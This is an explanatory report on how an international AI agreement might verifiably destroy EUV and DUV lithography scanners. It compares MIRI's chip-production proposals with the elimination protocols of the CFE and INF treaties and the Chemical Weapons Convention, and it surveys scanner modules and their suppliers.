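# Verified destruction of lithography scanners, modeled on arms-control elimination protocols

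## Lithography scanners and the case for destroying some of them

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to print a circuit pattern onto silicon. The machine that does this on a modern production line is called a scanner. No one can make advanced AI chips in quantity without scanners, so people who want international limits on AI have considered applying them to chip production. An agreement to do so might require states to retire some scanners permanently and let foreign inspectors confirm it. States have accepted such terms for tanks, missiles and chemical weapons plants, but not for scanners.

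### What a scanner does

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer, they coat a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film. The scanner then shines light through, or reflects it off, a master pattern called a mask to project a shrunken image onto the wafer while both mask and wafer move. Chemical steps fix the pattern and etch it into the material below, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The whole process has hundreds of steps and can take six months, according to the *Strategic report* for 2025 from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the scanner business.

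A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature a scanner can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. k₁ covers everything else engineers can tune, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of a dense pattern.

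The two kinds of scanner that matter for AI chips improve different terms in this formula. A DUV immersion scanner uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to about 1.35. With k₁ at its floor of 0.25, this gives a resolution of roughly 36 nanometres, and real machines come close to it. An EUV scanner instead shortens the wavelength, using extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. ASML puts the resolution at 13 nanometres for its standard machines (NA 0.33) and 8 nanometres for its newest "high-NA" ones (NA 0.55). Glass and air both absorb this light, so an EUV scanner needs mirrors instead of lenses and must operate in a vacuum.

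Immersion scanners can print finer patterns than the formula allows for one exposure, because a chipmaker can split a dense layer across two or more masks and expose it in turns. This is multiple patterning. It adds masks and process steps, and each extra exposure has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has produced chips of the 7-nanometre class this way without any EUV scanners. (Names like "7-nanometre" label generations of manufacturing process and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

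Most AI chips come from a more advanced process than that. According to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them on versions of its 5-nanometre process, probably in only two or three plants. At that level chipmakers use EUV scanners for the most intricate layers and DUV scanners for the remaining majority. An agreement that removed only EUV scanners would leave the slower immersion route open, but removing immersion scanners as well would greatly affect the production of ordinary chips.

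### Makers, yearly output and working life

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. ASML and Nikon both make immersion scanners, Canon makes simpler types, and Chinese firms are trying to catch up. The Tom's Hardware article *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* estimates that ASML has about 83% of the overall lithography market.

ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 lists 327 lithography systems sold, down from 418 in 2024. The 2025 total included 48 EUV scanners, four of them high-NA, and 279 DUV machines, 131 of which were immersion scanners by Tom's Hardware's count. So most of the advanced capacity the world adds each year comes from fewer than 200 machines, all made by one company.

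That number is rising fast. In July ASML (2026) announced 30% more capacity for 2027 in both classes and said it was looking at another 30% for 2028. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), the company said three months later that even this would not fully meet demand and that it wanted to add more than the second 30%. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

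| Year | EUV scanners | DUV immersion scanners | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 48 | 131 | Sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | about 170 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | 110 or more | 220 or more | Under study |

The EUV figures from 2026 onward exclude high-NA machines. In the last row, the second 30% is assumed to be in addition to the first.

The number of scanners already in the field is harder to establish. ASML's reported EUV sales since 2018 add up to roughly 300 machines by the end of 2025, and this year's output should take the total past 350. Immersion scanners have been on sale for much longer, and there are probably well over a thousand. These totals are based on sales, and an agreement would need a machine-by-machine inventory.

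Scanners rarely wear out. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to the *Strategic report*. Nearly all of the company's PAS 5500 machines, a line from the early 1990s, still run, and ASML plans to support them until at least 2035. Owners who no longer need a machine often sell it. ASML (2026) sold 27 used systems in 2025 alongside 300 new ones. Waiting for existing scanners to wear out would therefore take decades, and a scanner that has left one factory may well be working in another.

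### What the AI proposals say about chip production

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². States would find existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. No one could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI processors from 2022) outside those facilities.

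Chip production continues under this draft. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onward so that none go missing, and members control exports of chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips and factories still exist, a state that decides to break the agreement could move quickly, leaving the others little time to stop it. They write that rebuilding might take "a decade or more" if the parties had decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them. They chose the permissive version anyway to keep the benefits of present AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce would be enough.

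The notes on If Anyone Builds It treat equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. A particular concern is that a country could join, build up a chip supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraw. The notes would still allow licensed equipment sales between members. They propose a ban on all new AI chips only if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Inspectors would then have to check that plants were making other kinds of chip or had been decommissioned.

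A companion MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), goes further towards closure. In it, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. They think it is practical because the hardware is made in a few dozen advanced plants, which are large, expensive and fragile. One of their measures is to "verifiably shut down fabs" (chip factories), with satellite images and electricity monitoring as the evidence. They rate the technological readiness of this measure as high, meaning that there is no technical obstacle, but rate on-site inspection of working fabs as only medium.

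That rating is fair for whether a fab is running, but not for whether it could run again. A dark, cold building may hold forty working scanners, or none because the owner has moved them, and the two cases look much the same from orbit.

Neither MIRI paper gives a procedure for destroying scanners. They do not specify which parts would have to be destroyed, how inspectors would confirm the destruction, or what would happen to spare parts. No proposal published up to December 2026 appears to provide these details.

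### Monitoring, storage or destruction

A state that agrees to limit its chipmaking could keep its scanners running under inspection, seal them in storage, or destroy them. The MIRI papers do not compare these options, so most of the comparison below is inferred from their arguments and from the industry figures.

Monitored operation costs the least. The scanners keep printing chips for phones, cars and permitted AI, and the main expense is a permanent inspection force inside some of the most secretive factories in the world. Its weakness is that a state can leave the agreement, expel the inspectors, and keep its scanners, the engineers who run them, and any wafers already on the line. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones.

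A rough calculation shows how many AI processors one scanner could help such a government make. ASML rates its current standard EUV scanner at 220 wafers an hour, so a machine running half the hours in a year would make about 960,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 20 EUV layers, that is enough for 48,000 finished wafers. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI processors, and if half of them fail, the yearly yield is about 1.4 million. The assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two or three, and the state would also need immersion scanners, memory chips and a great deal of other equipment. Even so, the agreement covers clusters as small as 16 chips, and a single scanner could help make far more than that.

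Sealed storage keeps the scanners but stops their output. Someone has to pay every year for guards, seals, inspections and clean, temperature-controlled halls. In return, the other parties get a warning if a state leaves, because it must break the seals and then reinstall and recalibrate the scanners before it can print anything useful. That might take months, but hardly a decade. The one advantage storage has over destruction is that the parties can agree to reverse it. Barnett and colleagues list reversibility, once safety is assured, among the things a halt should provide for, and the MIRI draft is meant to lapse when the danger has passed. If the parties expect that to happen in five years, scrapping several hundred of the most complicated machines in existence looks wasteful.

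Most of the losses from destroying scanners come at the start. Owners lose machines that can cost hundreds of millions of euros each, and at present they could not simply order more, since ASML already expects to fall short of demand through 2028. The world also loses the chips those scanners would have made for other uses. In return, the parties gain time if the agreement breaks down. A state that leaves has to obtain new scanners before it can make advanced chips, and the others can use the interval for sanctions, negotiation or force.

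How long destroying scanners would delay a state that leaves the agreement depends on what else has been eliminated. The "decade or more" in the MIRI draft assumes that existing chips and the whole supply chain have been decommissioned, not just scanners. A state that still holds a large stock of AI chips could start training on the day it leaves, whatever has happened to its factories. If ASML were still building scanners at the planned rates, it could replace today's entire EUV fleet in about four years, though the departing state would have to be able to buy them. The Netherlands already requires an export licence for immersion scanners, and the EU extended that requirement to all its members in November 2025. A state shut out of that market would have to develop its own EUV machine, which took ASML more than two decades, with over €6 billion of research spending in 17 of those years.

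The argument for destruction is strongest where the parties expect a long agreement, doubt that it will hold, and are also willing to limit new scanners and existing chips. It is weak if they trust themselves to react within weeks of a withdrawal, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues count on. States could also destroy only the scanners that exceed an agreed ceiling and monitor the rest, much as they once did with tanks.

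### Three treaties that required destruction

That model comes from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty). The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990, and it took effect in 1992. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia brought the number of parties to 30. The treaty limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and allowed each side 20,000 tanks. By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 items, and counts that include later reductions exceed 70,000. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended theirs, so little of the treaty still operates.

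In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), agreeing to give up all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, accusing Russia of having deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The industry that could make new missiles had never closed, and sixteen days after the withdrawal the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range.

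The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for destroying scanners, because it covers the means of production as well as the weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993, entered into force in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. They also declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. These totals cover only what governments chose to declare. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors spent more than a decade questioning whether its declaration was complete.

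## How past treaties defined a destroyed tank, missile or chemical plant

The totals that states reported under these treaties depend on how each treaty defined destruction. A tank stopped counting against a CFE limit only after its owner had taken specified steps. The part of a treaty that sets out such steps is called an elimination protocol. The CFE and INF protocols describe them in great detail, down to the position of individual cuts. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires more destruction but describes it in far less detail.

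### A tank under the CFE Treaty

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) sets a general standard, that a reduced item must be beyond further military use or restoration, and gives detailed procedures for meeting it. An owner who follows one of these procedures has met the obligation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, the general standard matters most when the parties disagree about whether an owner followed the procedure.

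A tank must arrive at the destruction site with its hull, turret and main gun. The gun must include its tube (the barrel), the breech system that closes the rear end, and the trunnions (the pivots on which it tilts) with their mounts. All these parts must arrive joined together as a "complete assembly". Otherwise a state could take a hull from one wreck and a turret from another and claim credit for a tank it had never given up.

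A tank can count as a complete assembly without its engine or radios, because those parts are not listed. The owner may remove them beforehand and use them in other tanks. It may not reuse the listed parts; the negotiators agreed, for example, that a turret could not go into a new tank. They chose the listed parts through bargaining as well as on engineering grounds. For combat aircraft, only the fuselage is listed, because several states insisted on salvaging the wings.

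The owner can then choose among four methods, and can choose again for every tank. The method that most states used was severing, or cutting, which has seven steps:

1. Remove the special equipment on the chassis that the tank's weapons need in order to work.
2. Take off the turret.
3. Weld the breech block (the plug that closes the gun) to the breech ring around it in at least two places, or cut through one side of the ring.
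4. Cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring.
5. Cut through one trunnion and its mount in the turret.
6. Cut two sections out of the rim of the opening in the hull where the turret sits. Each must span at least 60 degrees of the circle and measure at least 200 millimetres from its inner to its outer edge.
7. Cut away the part of each hull side that contains the opening for the final drive, the gearing that turns the track.

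According to the Federation of American Scientists, the aim was to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. Damaging the gun removes firepower, and cutting away the hull sides removes mobility. A replacement turret cannot sit securely on the broken rim. According to the same analysis, artillery pieces have to lose both tube and breech because some have replaceable tubes, and an owner could fit a spare to a surviving breech to restore the gun. The same reasoning applies to tank guns.

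Explosive demolition requires charges in the gun tube, inside the turret, and on both faces of the hull wall. The charges must go off together and leave the hull and turret cracked and distorted, the gun tube split, and at least one road wheel station destroyed. For deformation, the owner disables the gun much as in severing, then squeezes the hull and turret until each loses at least 20 percent of its width. Smashing means dropping a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull cracks in at least three places and the turret in at least one. The ball must also disable a trunnion and visibly damage the breech ring and gun tube.

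An inspector can check the severing rules with a tape measure but must judge the smashing rules mostly by eye. The protocol lets the owner choose the tools. Most states used cutting torches, but Poland preferred an eight-ton wrecking ball, which was cheap and efficient according to the Federation of American Scientists. It needed a special pad underneath because an ordinary surface broke up after three or four drops. NATO's trials with explosives went badly, and deforming a tank worked well only after the metal was superheated, so states avoided both methods.

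### The looser tank rules of 1993

Ukraine had 2,450 tanks to destroy, and within a month of the treaty's entry into force in July 1992 its deputy defence minister said publicly that the work was too expensive. By December, Germany, Russia and Belarus had joined Ukraine in asking for cheaper procedures. The treaty allowed new methods if the Joint Consultative Group, its standing committee in Vienna, approved them. States with many weapons to destroy had obtained this clause during the negotiations because they worried that the agreed methods might prove burdensome.

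In April 1993 Russia invited the other parties to a military base outside Saint Petersburg. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cost of TLE Reductions* (TLE is treaty-limited equipment), Russian warrant officers showed that disabling only one side of a tank's drive system made the tank militarily ineffective, and that partial cuts were enough to disable the gun barrel and turret ring. The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved the additional procedures on 11 May.

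| Part of the tank | Severing rule of 1990 | Also acceptable from May 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breech | Weld the block to the ring, or cut the ring | Weld the wedge to the block, or cut a slot in the block |
| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut in two within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm |
| Turret opening | Remove two sections of the rim | Remove one section, or cut off the top of the hull from the front plate to the rear of the opening |
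| Final drives | Cut away both openings | Cut away one opening, or cut out a middle section of the hull at least 800 mm long |

The Saint Petersburg demonstration was good evidence that a tank with these cuts could not fight, but weaker evidence that it could not be restored, which the general standard also requires. A hull with one intact drive opening must be easier to repair than one with none. The parties evidently thought this difference was small compared with the savings. For an old tank they were probably right, because few armies would bother to rebuild a T-54 from a hull with a side missing.

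In June the Joint Consultative Group agreed that owners could put a whole armoured combat vehicle into a large cutting machine, a German idea nicknamed the "cheese slicer". The group was still adding procedures two years later (Joint Consultative Group, 1995). The loosest standard applied to weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals before signing the treaty and had separately promised to destroy or convert. Russia objected repeatedly to the cost. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that by 1996 the parties had agreed that Russia could, under certain conditions, leave the equipment in the open with the hoods up and let it decay.

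The definition of a destroyed tank became easier to meet once owners had to pay for the destruction. A scanner protocol would face the same pressure, and the parties would be wise to test the procedures on a real scanner before signing.

### An SS-20 missile and its launcher

The SS-20 was a Soviet missile with three warheads, carried on a large wheeled launcher. The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) sets a separate procedure for each of five SS-20 items: the missile, its launch canister, the launcher, the missile transporter vehicle, and the fixed structure built for the launcher. Past agreements had set a single procedure for a whole class of weapons, according to the analysis in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

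Before a missile reached the elimination site, the Soviet side could remove and keep its nuclear warhead devices and guidance elements. At the site, the crew either blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages. They then burned, crushed, flattened or blew up any surviving fuel, nozzles and motor cases. They crushed or flattened the instrument compartment and the front section, including the reentry vehicles that had held the warheads. A canister that had not been destroyed with its missile was destroyed in a similar way or cut in half.

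Eliminating the launcher took more steps. The crew removed the erector, the mechanism that raises a missile for firing, and cut each of its components into two roughly equal pieces. They removed the launch support equipment, then cut the erector's mountings and the vehicle's levelling supports off the chassis and cut the supports into two roughly equal pieces. Finally, they sawed or burned at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. The protocol did not require the owner to scrap the vehicle that remained.

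The protocol required more severe damage to American launchers. The chassis of each Pershing II launcher had to be cut in half, as the United States itself had proposed. In 1988, army engineers cut up nine of them with acetylene torches at Hausen in West Germany while ten Soviet inspectors watched. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Under INF Treaty Terms, Starts Dismantling Launchers in W. Germany* reported that each launcher had cost $830,000 and that the remains would be sold for scrap. The two sides accepted different degrees of damage because both left the launchers unable to launch a missile.

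A treaty on nuclear missiles let both sides keep the warheads. The White House told the Senate that destroying warhead devices and guidance elements would be meaningless unless the treaty also banned making new ones, and that such a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because warheads are small. It also said the United States wanted to keep the fissile material. The treaty did ban the production of new missiles, stages and launchers, which are larger and easier to monitor.

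The protocol also required the destruction of training missiles and training launchers, which could never have been fired, perhaps because leaving full-size copies in circulation would have made inspection much harder. It also limited what owners could learn from the destruction. A missile stage could not carry data-collecting instruments while it burned, and an inspector had to watch it until the burning ended. Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, but could collect flight data only for range safety.

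Scanners raise a similar problem. A state that owns machines it cannot build might learn a lot by taking them apart, and a requirement to destroy them would give its engineers an excuse to do so.

### Why the cuts avoid assembly joints

For each of several components, the INF procedures require crews to cut somewhere other than an assembly joint, where parts were made to be joined. If a crew took a launcher apart at its joints, another crew could put it back together. The White House said that cutting elsewhere makes reassembly substantially more difficult.

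The CFE rules for aircraft also guard against repair with spare parts. A state that chooses severing must cut the fuselage into three, with one cut just ahead of the cockpit and another in the central wing area. Any assembly joint near a cut must end up on the severed nose or tail. An attack helicopter's tail must also be cut off with its joint attached, because a mechanic could fit a tail from another helicopter to a joint left on the fuselage.

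A good workshop can still weld a chassis back together, and the rule is meant only to make restoration "substantially more difficult." But it can make repair slow and expensive enough that an owner who wanted another launcher might as well build a new one.

### A chemical weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover factories, and much of the equipment in a nerve-agent plant could also be used in a pesticide plant. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore divides equipment into two kinds.

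Specialized equipment includes the main production train, meaning the reactors and the machinery that separates and purifies the product. It also includes the machines that fill munitions and anything else that has touched the banned chemicals or would touch them if the plant ran. Other equipment counts if it was specially designed, built or installed for weapons production, such as corrosion-resistant vessels made of high-nickel alloys, containment enclosures and custom control panels. The definition also covers "dedicated spares for specialized equipment", so a spare reactor in the storeroom has the same status as the one in the plant.

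Standard equipment is equipment generally used in the chemical industry, including ordinary production machinery, fire-fighting gear, medical facilities and communications equipment.

Under the Convention's basic rule, the owner of a chemical weapons production facility must physically destroy all specialized and standard equipment and all specialized and standard buildings. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, sets out this rule in its *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The rule goes much further than the CFE rules, which let a state keep the engine of a tank it had cut up.

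The distinction between specialized and standard equipment still matters for declarations, for factories that made only the non-chemical parts of munitions, and for weapons plants that a state wants to convert. A state must declare its inventory of specialized equipment and any spare parts for it, and account for specialized equipment it has transferred or received since 1946. Factories that made only non-chemical parts face less strict rules. The owner must destroy the equipment designed or used exclusively for that work, including moulds and metal-forming dies, but can convert the standard equipment and the buildings to permitted uses.

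The Convention gives no lengths, angles or percentages for destroying a reactor. Each state chooses its own methods, then submits a detailed plan that lists everything it will destroy and proposes how to check each item. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, must agree to the combined plan for destruction and verification. Until destruction begins, the owner may carry out routine safety maintenance but may not replace any process equipment, since a state could otherwise renew a plant while supposedly waiting to demolish it.

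### Comparing the rules

| | CFE tank | INF missile system (SS-20) | Chemical weapons plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must be present | Hull, turret and main gun, joined together | Each item on the treaty's list, without the warhead devices and guidance elements if the owner prefers | Everything on a declared inventory |
| Permitted methods | Four at first, with more from 1993 | Set separately for each item, with some choice | Chosen by the owner, in a plan agreed with the Executive Council |
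| Required result | Measured cuts, a percentage of deformation or visible damage | Burned or crushed parts, pieces of about equal size, a minimum length off the chassis | Physical destruction, with no measurements |
| What the owner may keep | All unlisted parts | Warhead devices, guidance elements, most of the launcher vehicle | Nothing from the plant, unless it qualifies for conversion |

The differences make sense given the numbers. CFE members had to destroy tens of thousands of weapons, many of the same few types, so fixed procedures avoided a great deal of argument. The Convention had 97 declared production facilities, few enough for each to have its own plan, and their layouts and processes differed.

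Scanners look more like tanks in this respect. There are many of them in a limited number of models, and a procedure worked out for one EUV scanner should work for others of the same model. The Convention still has the better approach to spare parts. The CFE tank procedure requires an owner to give up the gun tube on the tank, but not a spare one in the depot. That is tolerable because a gun tube is of little use without a tank, but a similar exemption for scanners would be much less tolerable if an owner could rebuild most of a machine from spares in a warehouse.

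### Where the comparison breaks down

Applying these rules to scanners requires inference. The main difficulty is that a few heavy steel parts define a tank, while a scanner's value lies in how precisely certain parts are made and positioned.

A tank without a working gun or drive has obviously lost its function, and restoring it takes heavy work on the hull and gun. A scanner can fail without visible damage, since a slightly displaced mirror would spoil the pattern, and technicians could fix that by realigning the machine. A demonstration like the one outside Saint Petersburg would be nearly worthless for scanners, because it could show that a machine no longer printed but not how long a competent team would need to make it print again.

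Large visible damage could mislead inspectors into thinking a scanner was destroyed when critical parts were still usable. Suppose a protocol borrowed the 20 percent rule and required the owner to crush a scanner's outer frame until it had lost a fifth of its width. The wreck would look convincing in photographs, but if the owner had removed the projection optics beforehand, or if they survived the crushing, someone could install them in another machine. The protocol therefore has to specify damage to the parts that are hardest to replace.

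In another way, precision makes destruction easier. A welder can rejoin a steel chassis, and it will carry a load again even if it is slightly crooked. But no one could glue together a mirror that had been cut in two and recover a surface accurate enough for lithography, so the owner would need a new mirror. For such parts, a single cut, or perhaps a deep enough scratch, may do more lasting damage than several hours with a torch does to a tank.

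The INF Treaty's exemption for guidance elements would be dangerous to copy. It let the owner keep some of the missile's most precise parts while destroying the bulk of the missile. A similar exemption for scanners would let the owner crush the housing and keep the optics.

Still, one of the American reasons for the exemption applies here, because destroying optics gains little if ASML keeps supplying the same state with new ones. Verification, another of those reasons, is less of an obstacle. Projection optics are large assemblies made in small numbers and should be much easier to track than warheads, although smaller parts such as sensors might not be.

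The complete-assembly rule is attractive for scanners because an owner could otherwise present a worn-out light source and a broken wafer stage and claim to have given up a working machine. But a scanner, unlike a tank, does not travel in one piece. The maker ships it in parts and assembles it in the customer's factory, so moving it to a central destruction site would mean dismantling it first, which the CFE rule forbids. Inspectors would probably have to see the scanner assembled where it had been working, then either watch its destruction there or track every listed part to another site.

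The assembly-joint rule also needs adapting. Engineers designed many of a scanner's modules to be built, tested and replaced separately, so the boundaries between modules are large assembly joints. Separating the modules, or cutting the frame between them, would leave usable spares. The cuts have to go through the right components inside the modules.

Finally, the Convention's test for specialized equipment would not work for scanners without changes. It covers equipment designed, built or installed for weapons production rather than ordinary industry, but the same scanner may print AI processors and phone chips in the same week. A scanner agreement would instead have to define the equipment it covers by capability, using properties such as wavelength, numerical aperture and how accurately the machine aligns successive layers. It could then adopt the rule on dedicated spares almost unchanged,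 because a spare mirror made for an EUV scanner's projection optics has no obvious use elsewhere.

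## The modules of an EUV scanner and how hard each is to replace

Anyone trying to rebuild a partly destroyed EUV scanner would first look for spare modules. Some would be fairly easy to find because chip factories replace them regularly. Others come from a single supplier and can take longer to make than ASML takes to assemble and test a whole scanner.

The division into modules is clearest in ASML's high-NA scanner. It has eight main parts in four modules, and engineers can test each module separately before joining them at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023, *The High NA EUV exposure tool*).

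| Module | Main parts | Main site | Shared with the standard EUV scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Drive laser, source vessel | San Diego | Both |
| Optics | Illuminator, projection optics | Oberkochen, Germany | Neither |
| Mask | Mask stage, mask handler | Wilton, Connecticut | Probably the handler only |
| Wafer | Wafer stage, wafer handler | Veldhoven, Netherlands | Both |

Van Schoot and colleagues count five shared parts and describe the source, wafer stage and wafer handler as common to both types. The mask handler is presumably also one of the five, because the mask stage had to change. High-NA optics shrink the pattern eight times in the scanning direction instead of four, so the mask must move eight times as fast as the wafer, and its stage accelerates about four times as hard as before.

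If an agreement treated the two types differently, a state that retired its high-NA scanners but kept its standard ones could use more than half of the retired scanners' main parts as spares, perhaps with some adaptation. ASML wants the two types to share more parts and aims to have a common platform for its EUV scanners early in the next decade.

### Drive laser

The light begins as pulses from a carbon dioxide laser so large that it stands on the floor below the scanner. TRUMPF, a German maker of machine tools and industrial lasers, is the only supplier. Two small seed lasers produce weak pulses, and a chain of amplifiers strengthens them more than 10,000 times, to an average power of 40 kilowatts, by TRUMPF's figures. Access Laser has supplied the seed lasers, according to the Optics.org note *EUV laser amplifier system*.

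Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) reported that TRUMPF needed ten weeks to assemble one of these lasers. Its new factory had ten production bays, so it could build about 50 a year. That would have been enough for the 48 EUV scanners ASML sold in 2025 but not for the roughly 65 standard ones planned for 2026, so TRUMPF has probably expanded or become faster since. Its redesigned laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons, and TRUMPF (2025) scheduled series production for 2026.

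A factory does not normally replace the whole laser. TRUMPF reports availability above 99% and offers spare parts and retrofits for installed lasers. No other company makes a drive laser for ASML's scanners, but the underlying technology is common. Workshops around the world cut steel with carbon dioxide lasers of a few kilowatts. A state without access to TRUMPF would have to scale that technology up to 40 kilowatts in precisely timed pulses, which is a hard engineering job.

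### Source vessel and collector

The laser pulses enter a vacuum vessel, where a droplet generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each roughly 30 micrometres wide. A weak first pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger second pulse turns the disc into a plasma that emits EUV light. At that rate, a source running continuously would use about 400 grams of tin a day.

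ASML makes the source itself. In 2012 it bought Cymer, the San Diego company that developed the source, partly to secure its only supplier. Laser Focus World reported that Cymer was promoting an unstable 30-watt source in 2007, but that engineers did not show how to reach the 250 watts needed for volume production until 2014. According to Brown, ASML's current standard EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, reaches more than 500 watts with an improved droplet generator, drive laser and collector. ASML has tested a 1,000-watt source that fires three laser pulses at each of 100,000 droplets a second, but Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports that it is years from sale.

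Factories have to service the vessel often. The droplet generator was a major cause of lost production time in 2019, according to a writer for the website EUV Litho who toured ASML's factory that year. The model being assembled at the time let technicians add solid bars of tin without opening the vacuum. ASML has also made the vessel modular so that technicians can clean it, according to heise's *EUV Lithography*. There is no published figure for how long it takes to build a new vessel or droplet generator.

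Other groups have tried to make EUV light in quantity. Teams in Japan and Europe worked on tin-plasma sources before Cymer won the contest, and a Chinese prototype machine reportedly generates EUV light. xLight is designing a free-electron laser, which would produce the light from a beam of fast electrons instead of tin plasma. A scanner owner could not order any of these as a replacement today.

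The collector is the first mirror in the light's path and is shaped like the inside of a headlight. It gathers light from the plasma and sends it towards the scanner. Its position exposes it to flying tin, so a stream of gas protects its surface by turning tin fragments into compounds that the gas can carry away. The mirror still slowly gets dirty. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that sources typically run well over a year before technicians swap the collector for a clean one.

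Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, which summarises a talk by ASML, gives an earlier and much less favourable figure of a 10% loss in collector performance after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of constant firing. At that rate, a collector would lose more than half its performance in a year. Either collectors have improved a great deal since 2021 or owners keep using dim ones for a long time, and probably both.

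There must be many spare collectors. If the 350 or so EUV scanners in the world each need a new or cleaned collector every 18 months, factories install more than 230 a year, over three times the number of new scanners each year. Installing one has also become easier. Technicians once had to take apart a large section of the scanner to reach the collector, but since 2019 ASML has built in doors that give them access.

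### Illuminator and mask stage

The light passes from the collector through a narrow focus into the illuminator, which spreads it evenly over the part of the mask in use and controls the angles at which it arrives. Two of the illuminator's mirrors consist of many small facets, which motors tilt to produce different illumination patterns.

Even the best mirror coating in an EUV scanner reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. According to Bits&Chips, ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, cut the number of illuminator mirrors from four to three for the high-NA scanner. At 70% per mirror, removing one lets over 40% more light through. With three mirrors, the light enters the scanner almost horizontally, so ASML had to rotate the source by about 28 degrees. This rotation is the main complication in moving a source between the two types of scanner.

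The high-NA illuminator has about 25,000 parts and weighs more than six tons, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024). ZEISS is the only supplier. Technicians can swap the illuminator's mirror modules one at a time. Neither ZEISS nor ASML has published a replacement interval or a production time for the illuminator alone.

The mask stage holds the mask and sweeps it through the light in step with the wafer below. ASML builds it in Connecticut. In the high-NA machine, technicians can take the stage out without removing anything else, which suggests ASML expects to service or exchange it. The time needed to build a new one is not public.

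### Projection optics

The projection optics collect the light reflected from the mask and form the shrunken image on the wafer. In the high-NA scanner, they have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about twelve tons. ZEISS estimates that high-NA optics, including the illuminator, have about seven times the volume and weight of standard optics. At that ratio, a standard set, including its illuminator, would weigh around two and a half tons.

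The mirrors have to keep still as well as hold their shape. Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues (2024) report in *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* that mirror tilt is controlled to better than 0.1 nanoradian. That much tilt would move a reflected beam by 0.2 nanometres at a distance of one metre. Sensors and actuators inside the optics continually correct the mirrors, so good mirrors would not work in a damaged frame.

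ZEISS is again the only supplier, and its capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports that ASML acknowledged this in its 2025 annual report. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) also calls the optics a critical constraint. ZEISS is adding capacity, but its first new building at Oberkochen opened four years after groundbreaking.

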